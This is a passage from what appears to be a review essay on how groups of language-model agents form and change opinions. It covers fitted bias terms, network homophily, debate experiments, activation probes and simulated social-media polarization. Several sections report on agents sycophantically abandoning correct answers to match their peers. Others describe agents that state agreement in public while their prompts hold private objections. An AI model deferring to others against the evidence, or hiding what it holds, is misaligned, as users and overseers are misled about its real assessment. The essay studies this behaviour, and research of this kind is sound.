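| Model and topic | Neighbours (n) | First opinion (a) | Bias (β) | Attractor (b) | Share of final opinion from initial opinions |
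|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.308 | 0.35 | 2% |
| Gemma 3, guns | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 1% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.371 | 0.57 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.309 | 0.68 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, guns | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.261 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.54 | 2% |
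| Qwen3, guns | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 1% |

The last column, a/(a + β), is the share of the settled opinions that comes from initial opinions. Every round adds the initial opinions and the attractor again in the proportion a to β, while conversation only passes existing opinions between agents. The settled opinions therefore combine the two in that same proportion, whatever the network. The network affects only whose initial opinions make up their small share.

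The same reasoning suggests that stronger attachment to initial opinions would limit the bias. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the models' own biases shifted the outcome much less when a separate program kept agents attached to their initial opinions.

On runs that Probine and colleagues had not used for fitting, the bias term reduced the accumulated error in the average opinion by 81 to 88% for Llama and 56 to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved predictions on two topics but made them slightly worse on climate change. Including stubbornness barely improved the predictions. For several combinations of model and topic, equations that left out the neighbours were the most accurate by some measures.

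The bias term may reflect measurement error as well as the model's opinion. A program scored each post by comparing its wording with one text for the position and one against it. If that method makes ordinary posts look more favourable than they are, the error will appear in the fitted equation as an attractor. Agents that had not yet posted got a score based on their prompt, so a difference in style between prompt and post could also look like drift. Probine and colleagues accept that measurement may contribute to the term.

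In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) avoided this problem by having agents choose their own position from −2 to +2. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents, all connected to one another, started with moderate opinions. Over ten rounds, their average rose by 0.66 on vaccine mandates, 0.77 on aggressive climate action and 0.78 on stricter immigration rules, but by only 0.02 on AI regulation. Opinions barely moved in a matching Friedkin-Johnsen simulation. All the large shifts were towards "agree", even for the conservative position on immigration, so a bias towards agreement explains them at least as plausibly as a left-leaning default stance. The study included no negated statements that could separate these explanations.

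If the attractor is the main reason the older models fail, they should work better on a question about which the language model has no view. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five agents about a fictional person, with the question "What kind of person is Noah?" The Friedkin-Johnsen model described four of the five language models fairly well, and DeepSeek V3 followed plain averaging almost exactly. This is an easy test, because a DeGroot model of five agents has 20 adjustable weights and each discussion supplied only 95 updated opinions to fit. Still, we would expect this result without a strong attractor.

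### Groups that stay apart

A network can also prevent opposing groups from meeting. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, studied this with 100 agents that debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. At the start, half the agents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. The homophily setting h ranged from 0, where agents were linked only to the opposing group, to 1, where they were linked only to their own. After hearing an argument, an agent could accept it and move one step closer, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

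When homophily (h) was 0.25 or less, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved to the "agree" side within about 20 rounds. The shift slowed as homophily increased, and at h = 1 several opinions still coexisted after 100 rounds. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B stayed split about 50/50 at every level of homophily. They changed their opinions only when the prompt also listed their neighbours' opinions, and mainly in networks that mixed the two groups.

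Disagreement persists at h = 1 largely because of the simulation's rules. Two agents with the same opinion never changed, so two unanimous groups with no links between them would stay as they were. The study also used only one philosophical question and one network for each level of homophily.

A network can also strengthen a minority. When only ten of the 100 agents were in favour and h was 0, "agree" still became the most common opinion among the Llama agents. At h = 0, every link joins the two groups, so the ten account for half of all link ends and the other 90 hear only from them. Plain averaging would then take the population to the midpoint. The Llama agents went beyond it, which again suggests an attractor on the "agree" side.

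Probine and colleagues found that homophily made almost no difference, but they measured whether an agent gave more weight to like-minded posts among those it had read. Cau and colleagues instead varied which agents could communicate with each other. An agent that gives no extra weight to agents it agrees with may still never encounter one it disagrees with.

### Answers outside the range of opinions heard

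Dhayalkar (2026) makes the strongest claim against the importance of network structure, in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. To measure single updates, Dhayalkar gave a model a chat record in which it had stated its confidence in a claim, such as 35%. The next message reported another participant's confidence, such as 80%, and asked for an updated figure. The experiment combined seven levels of confidence on each side with four wordings and 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were common myths and 15 were unsettled. Including a control condition with no other participant, there were 73,080 exchanges across eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

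The table gives the percentage of updates that fell outside the range between the two opinions, before and after allowing for the model's drift in the control condition. It also gives the percentage of updates that moved away from the other participant when the two differed by at least 30 points. The last two columns show the average change in a pair's mean confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Outside the range | After allowing for drift | Away from the other | Change on true claims | Change on false claims |
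|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3 | 38.0 | 21.9 | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9 | 10.2 | 18.6 | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3 | 8.5 | 8.1 | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1 | 12.7 | 21.5 | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 8.0 | 13.2 | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0 | 4.9 | 24.2 | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | +0.187 | −0.088 |
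| Mistral 7B | 35.2 | 8.5 | 4.7 | +0.050 | −0.084 |

Repeated averaging would give zero in every column. Dhayalkar describes movement away from the other participant as repulsion, but an attractor can also produce it. Suppose an agent at 35% hears a peer at 80% and drops to 26%. The agent may be reacting against the peer, or it may be moving toward the model's default view that the claim is false. In seven of the eight models, most updates outside the range disappear after the correction for drift, which favours the second explanation.

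Groups of larger models can also move outside the range of their starting opinions. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose illnesses from lists of symptoms. With Llama 3.1 70B, confidence in the correct disease often rose above every agent's starting level. An equation with a hidden anchor for each agent explained 44% of the variance in opinion changes in new runs, compared with about 5% for older equations. For gpt-oss-20b, the anchor made predictions worse, but plain averaging explained only 13% of the variance.

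### How a small bias accumulates

Dhayalkar also derived what happens if every round of exchanges raises the average opinion m by the same small amount b. After T rounds,

m(T) = m(0) + Tb,

until the average reaches its maximum of 1. Starting from 0.30 with a bias of 0.01 per exchange, the average rises to 0.31, then 0.32, and reaches 1.00 after (1.00 − 0.30)/0.01 = 70 exchanges. If it starts at 0.70, it needs only 30. The initial opinions determine how long the process takes but not where it ends, and the network does not appear in the formula. "Exchange" here means one for every agent, because a single conversation among thousands of agents would barely move the average.

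The derivation assumes that the bias stays constant until everyone is certain, but a pull towards an attractor weakens as the group approaches it. Suppose the first step is again from 0.30 to 0.31, but each step covers the same fraction of the remaining distance to the attractor. If the attractor is at 1.00, the average after 70 steps is 0.74. If the attractor is at 0.60, the average is 0.57 and will never exceed 0.60. We therefore cannot predict where a population will end up by measuring the bias at a single starting opinion.

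Dhayalkar's own simulations, which placed 10,000 agents on 27 networks for 30 rounds, illustrate the problem. Running live models at that scale would have cost too much, so each agent followed a rule fitted to the measured exchanges. With four of the eight models, the populations mostly ended up believing false claims, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Qwen2.5 7B was one of the four, and 83% of its runs ended in belief, although its average change on false claims was −0.025. That average covers 15 claims and every combination of opinions, whereas the simulations used two of the false claims and their results depended on the bias at the opinions the agents held.

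### Whether the network matters

In the simulations of 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity on its own explained none of the variance in the final average opinion. This is compatible with the findings of Yazici and colleagues, who used connectivity to predict how fast opinions converge, as DeGroot's theory does. If initial opinions are scattered at random over a large network, even agents that average perfectly will usually end near the initial average, however they are connected. A better argument against the classical theory is that for three of the eight models, the starting average had practically no effect on the final one.

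In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly simulated agents agreed on one of two words, and which word they chose. Up to 100,000 agents played a game in which two agents meet and try to choose the same word. Each agent followed response probabilities taken from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B or Phi-4. Agreement took up to twelve times longer on sparse networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. One of the exceptions was GPT-4o's choice between "tall" and "short". "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when any two agents could meet, but "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had only four neighbours.

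An agent's position in the network matters more when some agents never change. On the network with the largest hubs, Passaro and colleagues needed a median of 3% committed agents to overturn an established word if those agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest connections. In Dhayalkar's simulations, committed agents made up at most 10% of the population and moved the average by no more than 0.15. The two results may therefore be compatible, although a word convention differs from a belief because agents gain by matching each other and neither word is true or false.

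There is less evidence on political opinions. Dhayalkar tested only factual claims, and a drift towards belief or disbelief need not predict a drift to the left or right. Probine and colleagues included gun control, where Llama gave its neighbours almost no weight and Gemma gave them about as much weight as the bias. However, they assigned initial opinions at random instead of grouping like-minded agents. Cau and colleagues sorted agents by opinion, but not on a political question. None of these experiments shows whether separate communities would keep politically opposed agents apart for long.

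Results from small models may also not hold for the largest ones. Size did not predict the outcome even within Dhayalkar's experiment, where populations of Qwen2.5 7B mostly accepted the false claims and those of the 3B version rejected them. More capable agents may also use information about the network itself, and a rule that takes only two opinions as input cannot reproduce that reasoning. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a game in which agents had to agree on a colour. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed switching to blue because "a larger Blue cluster exists beyond" its neighbours.

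Dhayalkar's smaller test with live models is more informative than the simulation of 10,000 agents. Groups of 12 agents exchanged confidence levels for eight rounds on four kinds of network. Changing the network moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The fitted rule also predicted the next round better than averaging did. But the agents exchanged only numbers in a fixed sentence, without arguments, so the test does not show that the rule would hold in a real debate.

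A more direct test would run live agents with the same mix of political opinions in two arrangements, once scattered over the network and once sorted into like-minded communities, and let them argue until their views stop changing. If both populations end at the same average and the sorted one only takes longer, the network affects only how fast opinions change. It also affects where opinions end up if the communities settle on different ones.

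## Experiments on why agents come to agree

Suppose two agents, Carl and Dana, finish a debate on climate change with nearly the same rating. They may have deferred to each other, which is sycophancy towards another agent instead of a user. Or they may share a default stance because they run on the same model, in which case both would have drifted to that rating without the debate. The shared text could also be the cause, because after a few rounds the prompt contains many sentences about floods and heatwaves, and these make the model more likely to produce similar ones, regardless of which agent wrote the earlier sentences.

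All three causes can operate at once, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes the set-up.

| Change to the experiment | Deference | Shared default | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the other agents | Convergence stops | It continues | It continues if agents reread their own text |
| Keep the messages but name no speaker | It weakens | No change | No change |
| Mix models with different defaults | No change | It weakens | No change |
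| Make the agents less sycophantic | It weakens | No change | No change |

The explanations also predict different final opinions. If agents defer to one another, they settle on the view with more speakers or firmer ones. If they share a default view, they settle on that view in every run. If the shared text causes the agreement, the result depends on what an agent happened to say early on.

### Debates with right answers

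Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. Their agents, running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of debates that did not end with every agent right, counting only debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. For two agents without a judge, the rate was 55 to 63% on difficult academic questions and 80 to 86% on common-sense questions.

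The high rate doesn't show that agents usually gave in, because it also counts debates in which the disagreement persisted. Two agents that never changed their answers would score 100%. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent abandoned a correct answer, and found a correlation of 0.90 with a sycophancy score that GPT-5-mini assigned after reading the debates. That correlation follows partly from how the score was defined. GPT-5-mini's instructions described sycophancy as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning, and an agent that swaps a right answer for a peer's wrong one will usually fit that description.

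They also varied the agents' prompts from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Very agreeable agents typically produced the worst results, although accuracy differed by at most 5.9 points between the best and worst combinations. Instructions to be agreeable can thus do some harm, but we cannot infer from this how much agents defer when nobody has asked them to. Pairs of different models had slightly lower collapse rates than pairs of the same model, so identical weights are not necessary for these failures.

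Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added the control that Yao and colleagues lacked. Teams of ten agents running on the same small model answered mathematics and science questions over three rounds. Each agent saw the other nine agents' answers and reasoning in the debate condition, reasoning about unrelated problems in the second condition, and only its own previous answer in the third. The table gives the average percentage of agents that chose their team's most popular answer in the last round.

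| | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 83.5 | 71.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 67.6 | 40.1 | 46.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 42.3 | 48.7 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 90.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 79.6 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, science | 83.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

Most of the agreement in the Qwen teams was present without any contact between agents, as expected if they share a default. Reading what peers wrote raised agreement by about 10 points for Qwen and 16 to 21 for Llama. Unrelated reasoning did not raise it, so the increase came from what the peers wrote about the question rather than from a longer prompt. The extra agreement did not make the teams more accurate, and agents working alone were more accurate in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance.

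Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish conformity from two other ways debate can fail. In the first, which they call contextual fragility, peer messages disrupt an agent's reasoning without drawing it to the majority. In mathematics, Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers and agreed with each other less. This example is doubtful because replies were limited to 350 tokens. On the science questions, the same limit made 82% of Ministral's answers unreadable, and after the researchers raised it, the rate at which agents gave the majority's answer rose from 19.5% to 80.5%. The second failure occurs in the vote. Qwen's agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, but the team's majority answer was still worse than without debate.

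### The same message without a speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the effect of a peer message's speaker from the effect of its answer. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read a short text and answered again. In the main conditions, the text was six lines that all asserted the wrong option the model had considered most likely.

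| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The same from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel overturned 69 percentage points more answers than a request to double-check, and about four fifths of that increase remained when the statement had no speaker. Attributing the statement to anonymous people changed fewer answers than leaving it unattributed. Asserting an option that did not exist changed only 15.2% of answers, so the models did not follow just any text. In a smaller test, labelling the lines as an unrelated random string roughly halved their effect. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer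 as evidence, which fits the shared-text explanation better than deference to peers. However, a model might attribute an unsigned statement to whoever wrote the prompt and defer to that person.

Models seem to defer to others even before preference training, which is usually blamed for the tendency. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in four model families. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base models gave in to wrong peers at least as often as the tuned versions.

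### From facts to politics

In all these experiments, the peers pulled the model away from the answer it would have given by itself. The experiments are therefore good tests of deference and shared text, because the model's default stance works against both. In a debate between Carl and Dana, Carl's persona is far from the default and Dana's is close to it, so deference, shared text and the default stance all push him toward her position. The factual experiments show that models can yield to messages in their prompt, but we cannot use them to determine how much of Carl's movement this explains.

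Political questions also lack a right answer. An agent that gives up a correct sum for a wrong one has clearly made a mistake, but a Republican agent that accepts a good argument about flooding may have been persuaded. A better political test would make the possible causes of agreement push in opposite directions, for example by placing one Democrat among several Republicans on a topic where the model's default is on the left. Deference and shared text would move the Democrat to the right, while the default would counter that shift. The debates in which two Republicans became more moderate together already favour the default as an explanation.

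### Less sycophancy, same collapse

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or assigned views. They converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated.

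The agents kept using new words, but the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten. Separate conversations also stayed fairly similar. On six topics from Reddit, with equal amounts of text, human discussions moved 0.51 from their starting point and the models' discussions moved 0.37. Kong and colleagues call this narrowing semantic collapse. They tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored coherent variety.

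One of the interventions was activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes, say, sycophantic replies from independent ones, then add or subtract it while the model writes. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it or altering the prompt. Kong and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy pattern at one layer of Llama 3 8B. This reduced the model's measured bias towards compliance by 58%, but the conversations narrowed as before.

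If the narrowing were proportional to this kind of sycophancy, cutting the sycophancy by 58% should have visibly reduced the narrowing. The result therefore counts against sycophancy as the main cause of the collapse in this model. It does not rule out a smaller contribution, because there were only three runs of 200 rounds with steering and three without. Most other interventions increased the range of vocabulary, but steering did not, so it may have made the text more repetitive and hidden a gain in variety.

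The result is even weaker evidence on whether deference makes agents agree. The two main measures compare a conversation with its own beginning and with other conversations, but neither compares the agents with each other. Weaker deference might also delay agreement without preventing it. In the averaging rule used for debates, the gap between two agents is multiplied by 1 − 2α each round. The gap halves in about three rounds when α is 0.1 and in about eight when α is 58% lower, so in both cases the agents agree long before round 200.

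In another condition of the study, a single agent that reread its own output showed the same early movement followed by a plateau, so the collapse can occur without another agent to defer to. Groups that combined GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 were not reliably more varied, so the collapse does not require identical weights. Both results favour shared text as the explanation, although models trained on similar data may have similar defaults.

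Kong and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier parts of its prompt. Some of these, called induction heads, match the current passage to a similar earlier one and make the model more likely to repeat what came next. In 759 such cases in Llama's transcripts, the repeated continuation was the model's top prediction 61% of the time. This is a plausible explanation for why the agents' text becomes repetitive, but nobody has tested it by disabling the heads and checking whether the text becomes more varied.

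A model's default leaning still seems to affect where conversations end up. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted towards collectivist language, while the other two models in that analysis drifted towards individualist language. Since the agents had no opinions to defend, the study is better evidence about how conversations become repetitive than about how Republicans and Democrats come to agree.

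### What remains after an agent gives in

An agent that joins the majority could have been persuaded, or it could only be repeating the majority's answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference inside the model. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model normally has to work out "Spain", which Ni and Zou call the bridge. Three scripted peers then insist on "Rome", and the agent answers again. Nobody ever writes "Spain", so any trace of it must come from the model's own processing. (In practice, agents of three of the four models never gave in about capitals, and the results come mostly from other questions, such as the country of a person's birth city.)

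Ni and Zou took the activations of intermediate layers just before the agent's second answer and translated them into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The older method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. The newer Jacobian lens first adjusts for the average effect of the later layers. The score is how often the bridge is among the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, minus how often an unrelated control, such as another country, is. Ni and Zou fixed the layers, question types and hypotheses before collecting the test data.

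They repeated the experiment with the agent's first answer hidden, in case the model was only recovering "Spain" from "Madrid" earlier in the transcript. The table gives the percentage of agents that gave in and the bridge score for those agents.

| | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
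| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, agents of all four models still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. But the question was still in the prompt, and a model that reads about the country of the Sagrada Familia may infer "Spain" whatever answer it is about to give. Ni and Zou therefore warn that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. The agents also represented the bridge behind the majority's answer, at least on average.

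A low score is harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents to state the wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the score was 0.25 for the smaller Qwen model and at most 0.04 for the others, even though nobody had persuaded these agents. Llama's 0.03 is therefore not evidence of a sincere change of mind, but it is consistent with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that peer pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning features.

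To test whether the bridge still mattered, Ni and Zou steered the models by adding its pattern to their activations. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for a control bridge. Steering had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose this strength after seeing the results, and the intervals for the larger Qwen model just touch. The scores also depend on the cut-off. Three of the four models score 0.00 when it is the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100.

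Hiding the smaller Qwen model's own earlier answer raised its rate of giving in to its peers from 8% to 89%, even though the same peers made the same claim. An agent's own words can evidently influence it as strongly as its peers' words, which supports the shared-text explanation. In Llama, hiding the answer had the opposite effect.

A political version of the probe would be difficult to design. No single unstated premise leads to Carl's view of climate policy the way "Spain" leads to "Madrid". Researchers could look for "Republican" in the model's activations as it plays Carl, but his persona stays in the prompt, so they would probably find it even if he had changed his position completely.

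### Public agreement and private opinions

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each believes the others support it. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to reproduce this with groups of 20 agents. Prompts gave 16 of them a private objection to a policy, and the other four supported it. Across 100 scenarios and eight models, 64 to 94% of the objectors conformed in public. Among topics, the rate was lowest for politics, at 78%.

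YS counted neutral statements as conforming, and classified statements by keywords such as "concerns" and "reasonable". The prompt also told objectors that others seemed supportive and that they should try to fit in. Without either line, 52 to 92% still conformed, which YS takes as evidence that conformity emerges from the interaction. But the prompt still presented the objection as a private belief, which is a hint to keep quiet. No condition measured what objectors would say in public before hearing anyone else, so deference to the group is only one possible reason for their silence.

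The evidence also doesn't fully support the title. YS asked agents for their private views only before the discussion, and afterwards asked three models how many others they thought opposed the policy. GPT-4o's average estimate was 49%, when the true figure was 80%. The experiment shows that agents can state less opposition than their prompts contain, but not that their private answers would have stayed the same after the discussion.

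When one agent then openly objected, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, in at most 26% with the other models, and in none with Kimi K2.7. The stability of a consensus may therefore depend on the model. In human groups, a single dissenter can sometimes make a norm collapse quickly.

### When agreement counts as a change of mind

An agent's opinion exists only as its answer to a particular prompt, so an agent has changed its mind only if its new position stays the same when the prompt changes. Asking the agent for a private rating after the debate is a partial test, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that such ratings shifted. But a private rating still follows the same transcript, and repeated text can affect it as much as it affects what the agent says in the debate.

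A stricter test would give Carl whatever memory of the debate the simulation normally stores, start a new conversation between him and a fellow Republican, and ask for his rating again. If he returns to 4, his agreement with Dana was confined to their conversation. If he stays at 7, the change is stable, though the default stance could still have caused it.

To find out why the agents come to agree, researchers could run two other versions of the debate. In one, Carl reconsiders his rating several times alone, and in the other he reads Dana's arguments as unsigned text. Any change in his rating in the first version happens without contact with Dana. Any further change in the second comes from the text, and only additional change in the full debate could be deference to Dana.

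## Simulated social media and a real network of AI agents

In most of the debates and networks so far, the experimenters decided who heard whom, and opinions often converged. Social media users choose whom to follow. When researchers give agents that choice, Democratic and Republican agents separate almost completely.

### Reposting and following

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple imitation of Twitter with 500 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They took the personas from ANES respondents and had a language model add an occupation, hobbies and a public biography. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks an agent at random and shows it ten posts, five from agents it follows and five popular ones from others. As in the simulation described at the start, an agent that reposts something sees the biography and follower count of the post's author and decides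 whether to follow them. If Carl reposts a complaint about fuel taxes and follows its author, the author's later posts can appear among the five he sees from agents he follows. His repost may also bring the author to his own followers' attention.

The E-I index measures how far the parties have separated:

EI = (E − I) / (E + I),

where E is the number of follow links between the parties and I is the number within them. If two of ten links cross party lines, the index is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. It is −1 when no link crosses, and about 0 when two equally large parties follow each other at random. The share of links that cross is (1 + EI)/2.

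Over five runs the index averaged −0.84, which means that only 8% of links crossed party lines. The top tenth of agents had 75 to 80% of all followers. Strong partisans had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisan strength explained about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed for real platforms. The table gives averages over five runs.

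| Platform | Follow rate | Most followers of any agent | Most reposts of any post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6% | 203 | 243 |
| Newest posts first, no ranking by popularity | 69.5% | 56 | 57 |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 74.2% | 132 | 121 |
| More posts from the other party | 77.1% | 188 | 181 |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | 64.3% | 168 | 180 |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 81.5% | 190 | 169 |
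| Biographies hidden | 68.5% | 192 | 200 |

The chronological feed spread attention most evenly. It lowered the Gini index from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means all agents have the same number of followers and 1 means one agent has them all. However, the parties stayed as separate as before, and strong partisans gained influence. Posts that showed empathy and reasoning did most to mix the parties, but the E-I index rose only to −0.74, which means 13% of links were between parties. One of the five runs of the unchanged platform also reached −0.74. Showing agents more posts from the other party made little difference.

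Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media rather than in ranking algorithms. In their account, emotional reposting determines who becomes visible and gains followers. They tested each change in an extreme form and regard the results as upper bounds on what it could achieve.

Their results support this better for party separation than for unequal attention. They describe the unchanged platform as free of recommendation algorithms, but half of its feed consists of posts chosen for popularity, and removing that ranking made attention much less unequal. The party separation remained without the ranking, but it could have come from either reposting or the personas.

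### Friends chosen from a list

Models also separate the parties when there is no platform. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave models 50 personas that reflected the US population in gender, age, race, religion and party. In the "local" method, the model played one persona at a time and chose that persona's friends from a list of the others. In the "sequential" method, the list also included the friendships chosen so far.

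With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of friendships that crossed party lines, divided by the share expected if party made no difference, was 0.18 for the local method and 0.34 for the sequential one, compared with 0.53 in Twitter data. The Twitter figure may be low because it comes from people who followed politicians. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines.

The model cited political party in 87% of its reasons for choosing a friend, and religion in 43%. Party remained the strongest influence when the researchers assigned traits at random, so its effect did not come only from its correlation with race or religion. The models' networks seemed less divided by race and religion than real ones, so the models did not exaggerate every kind of similarity between friends.

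Adding interests did not help, because the model wrote the interests too. It listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Model-written life stories have the same problem, because extra detail brings in more of the model's stereotypes.

With two equal parties, a ratio of 0.18 corresponds to an E-I index of −0.82, almost the same as on the platform. The comparison is rough, since the models and personas differ. But these friendships formed without a feed, reposts or follower counts, so a platform is not necessary for this degree of separation.

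### Removing the partisan sentences

Michailidis and colleagues tested the personas by keeping Larooij and Törnberg's platform and changing only the text describing the agents. They ran each version ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps per run. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini and the feed that favours posts from the other party. Three other models and a chronological feed gave consistent results.

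They removed three layers of text, one after another:

- statements about whom the agent loves or hates, such as "You love Democrats";
- the agent's party, such as "You are a strong Democrat";
- the agent's vote in 2020.

The agents were still political because even the most reduced personas kept the respondent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the problems the respondent considered most important.

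Before each simulation, the agents answered questions about the two parties. With full personas, the gap in their warmth towards the two parties was 15 points wider than among the ANES respondents. All Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements from the personas brought the warmth gap to the human level but left these judgements unchanged. The judgements softened only when the party label was also removed.

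The network followed a similar pattern, with almost no links crossing party lines when the personas were complete. It changed most once both the love and hate statements and the party label were removed. The table compares each version with the ANES answers and with Twitter, where Halberstam and Knight found that 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals.

| Persona | Gap in warmth | Republicans who follow Democrats | Democrats who follow Republicans |
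|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Too wide | Almost none | Almost none |
| Without love and hate | About right | Almost none | Almost none |
| Also without party | Too narrow | Closest to Twitter | Too few |
| Also without vote | Too narrow | Less close | Closest to Twitter |

No version is right in every column. A researcher who checked only the warmth gap would choose the second version, even though its network is still almost completely divided.

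The Twitter figures are also imperfect benchmarks. Halberstam and Knight studied people who followed politicians, and Gopal and colleagues' figure of 21.5% cross-party links comes from US legislators. Both groups are probably more partisan than the general public that ANES samples. An accurate simulation might therefore have more cross-party links than these benchmarks, which would put the full personas even further from reality.

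The removed sentences accurately summarized respondents' survey answers. A persona without them describes the person less completely but behaves more like real people on some measures. This suggests that leaving out information offsets the model's tendency to exaggerate what remains. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend such removals for testing how much a conclusion depends on the persona, not for finding the correct persona.

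### Private instructions and public biographies

Each agent has a private persona and a public biography. The persona is included in every request to the model and guides what the agent reposts and whom it follows. Other agents see the biography, which is at most 140 characters long. Removing partisan statements from the biographies alone barely changed the network, but removing them from both texts changed it greatly.

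Agents therefore separate by party even without partisan biographies. They may still be responding to each other's politics, because an agent with a full persona writes partisan posts, which can reveal its side as clearly as a biography would. Biographies might also matter more if the personas were weaker.

Another test gave half the agents the sentence "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". This did not reduce political separation. With fewer political sentences, agents sorted themselves more by soccer instead, though never as strongly as by politics. This fits the explanation that a model treats each sentence in a persona as something to act on. But the soccer effect soon levelled off, so the number of competing sentences cannot be the whole explanation. Models seem to treat politics as a better reason than sport for avoiding someone.

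Michailidis and colleagues end with an eight-point checklist. They recommend that researchers publish the exact persona text and the rules that produced it, keep private personas separate from public biographies, and state which traits they mean as instructions. Researchers should also test the effect of removing and rewording parts of the persona, compare the results with several human benchmarks, and report the size of each effect on several models. Finally, they should vary whatever their conclusion is about. For example, a claim about platforms requires testing the same personas on different platforms.

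### What remains of the conclusions about platforms

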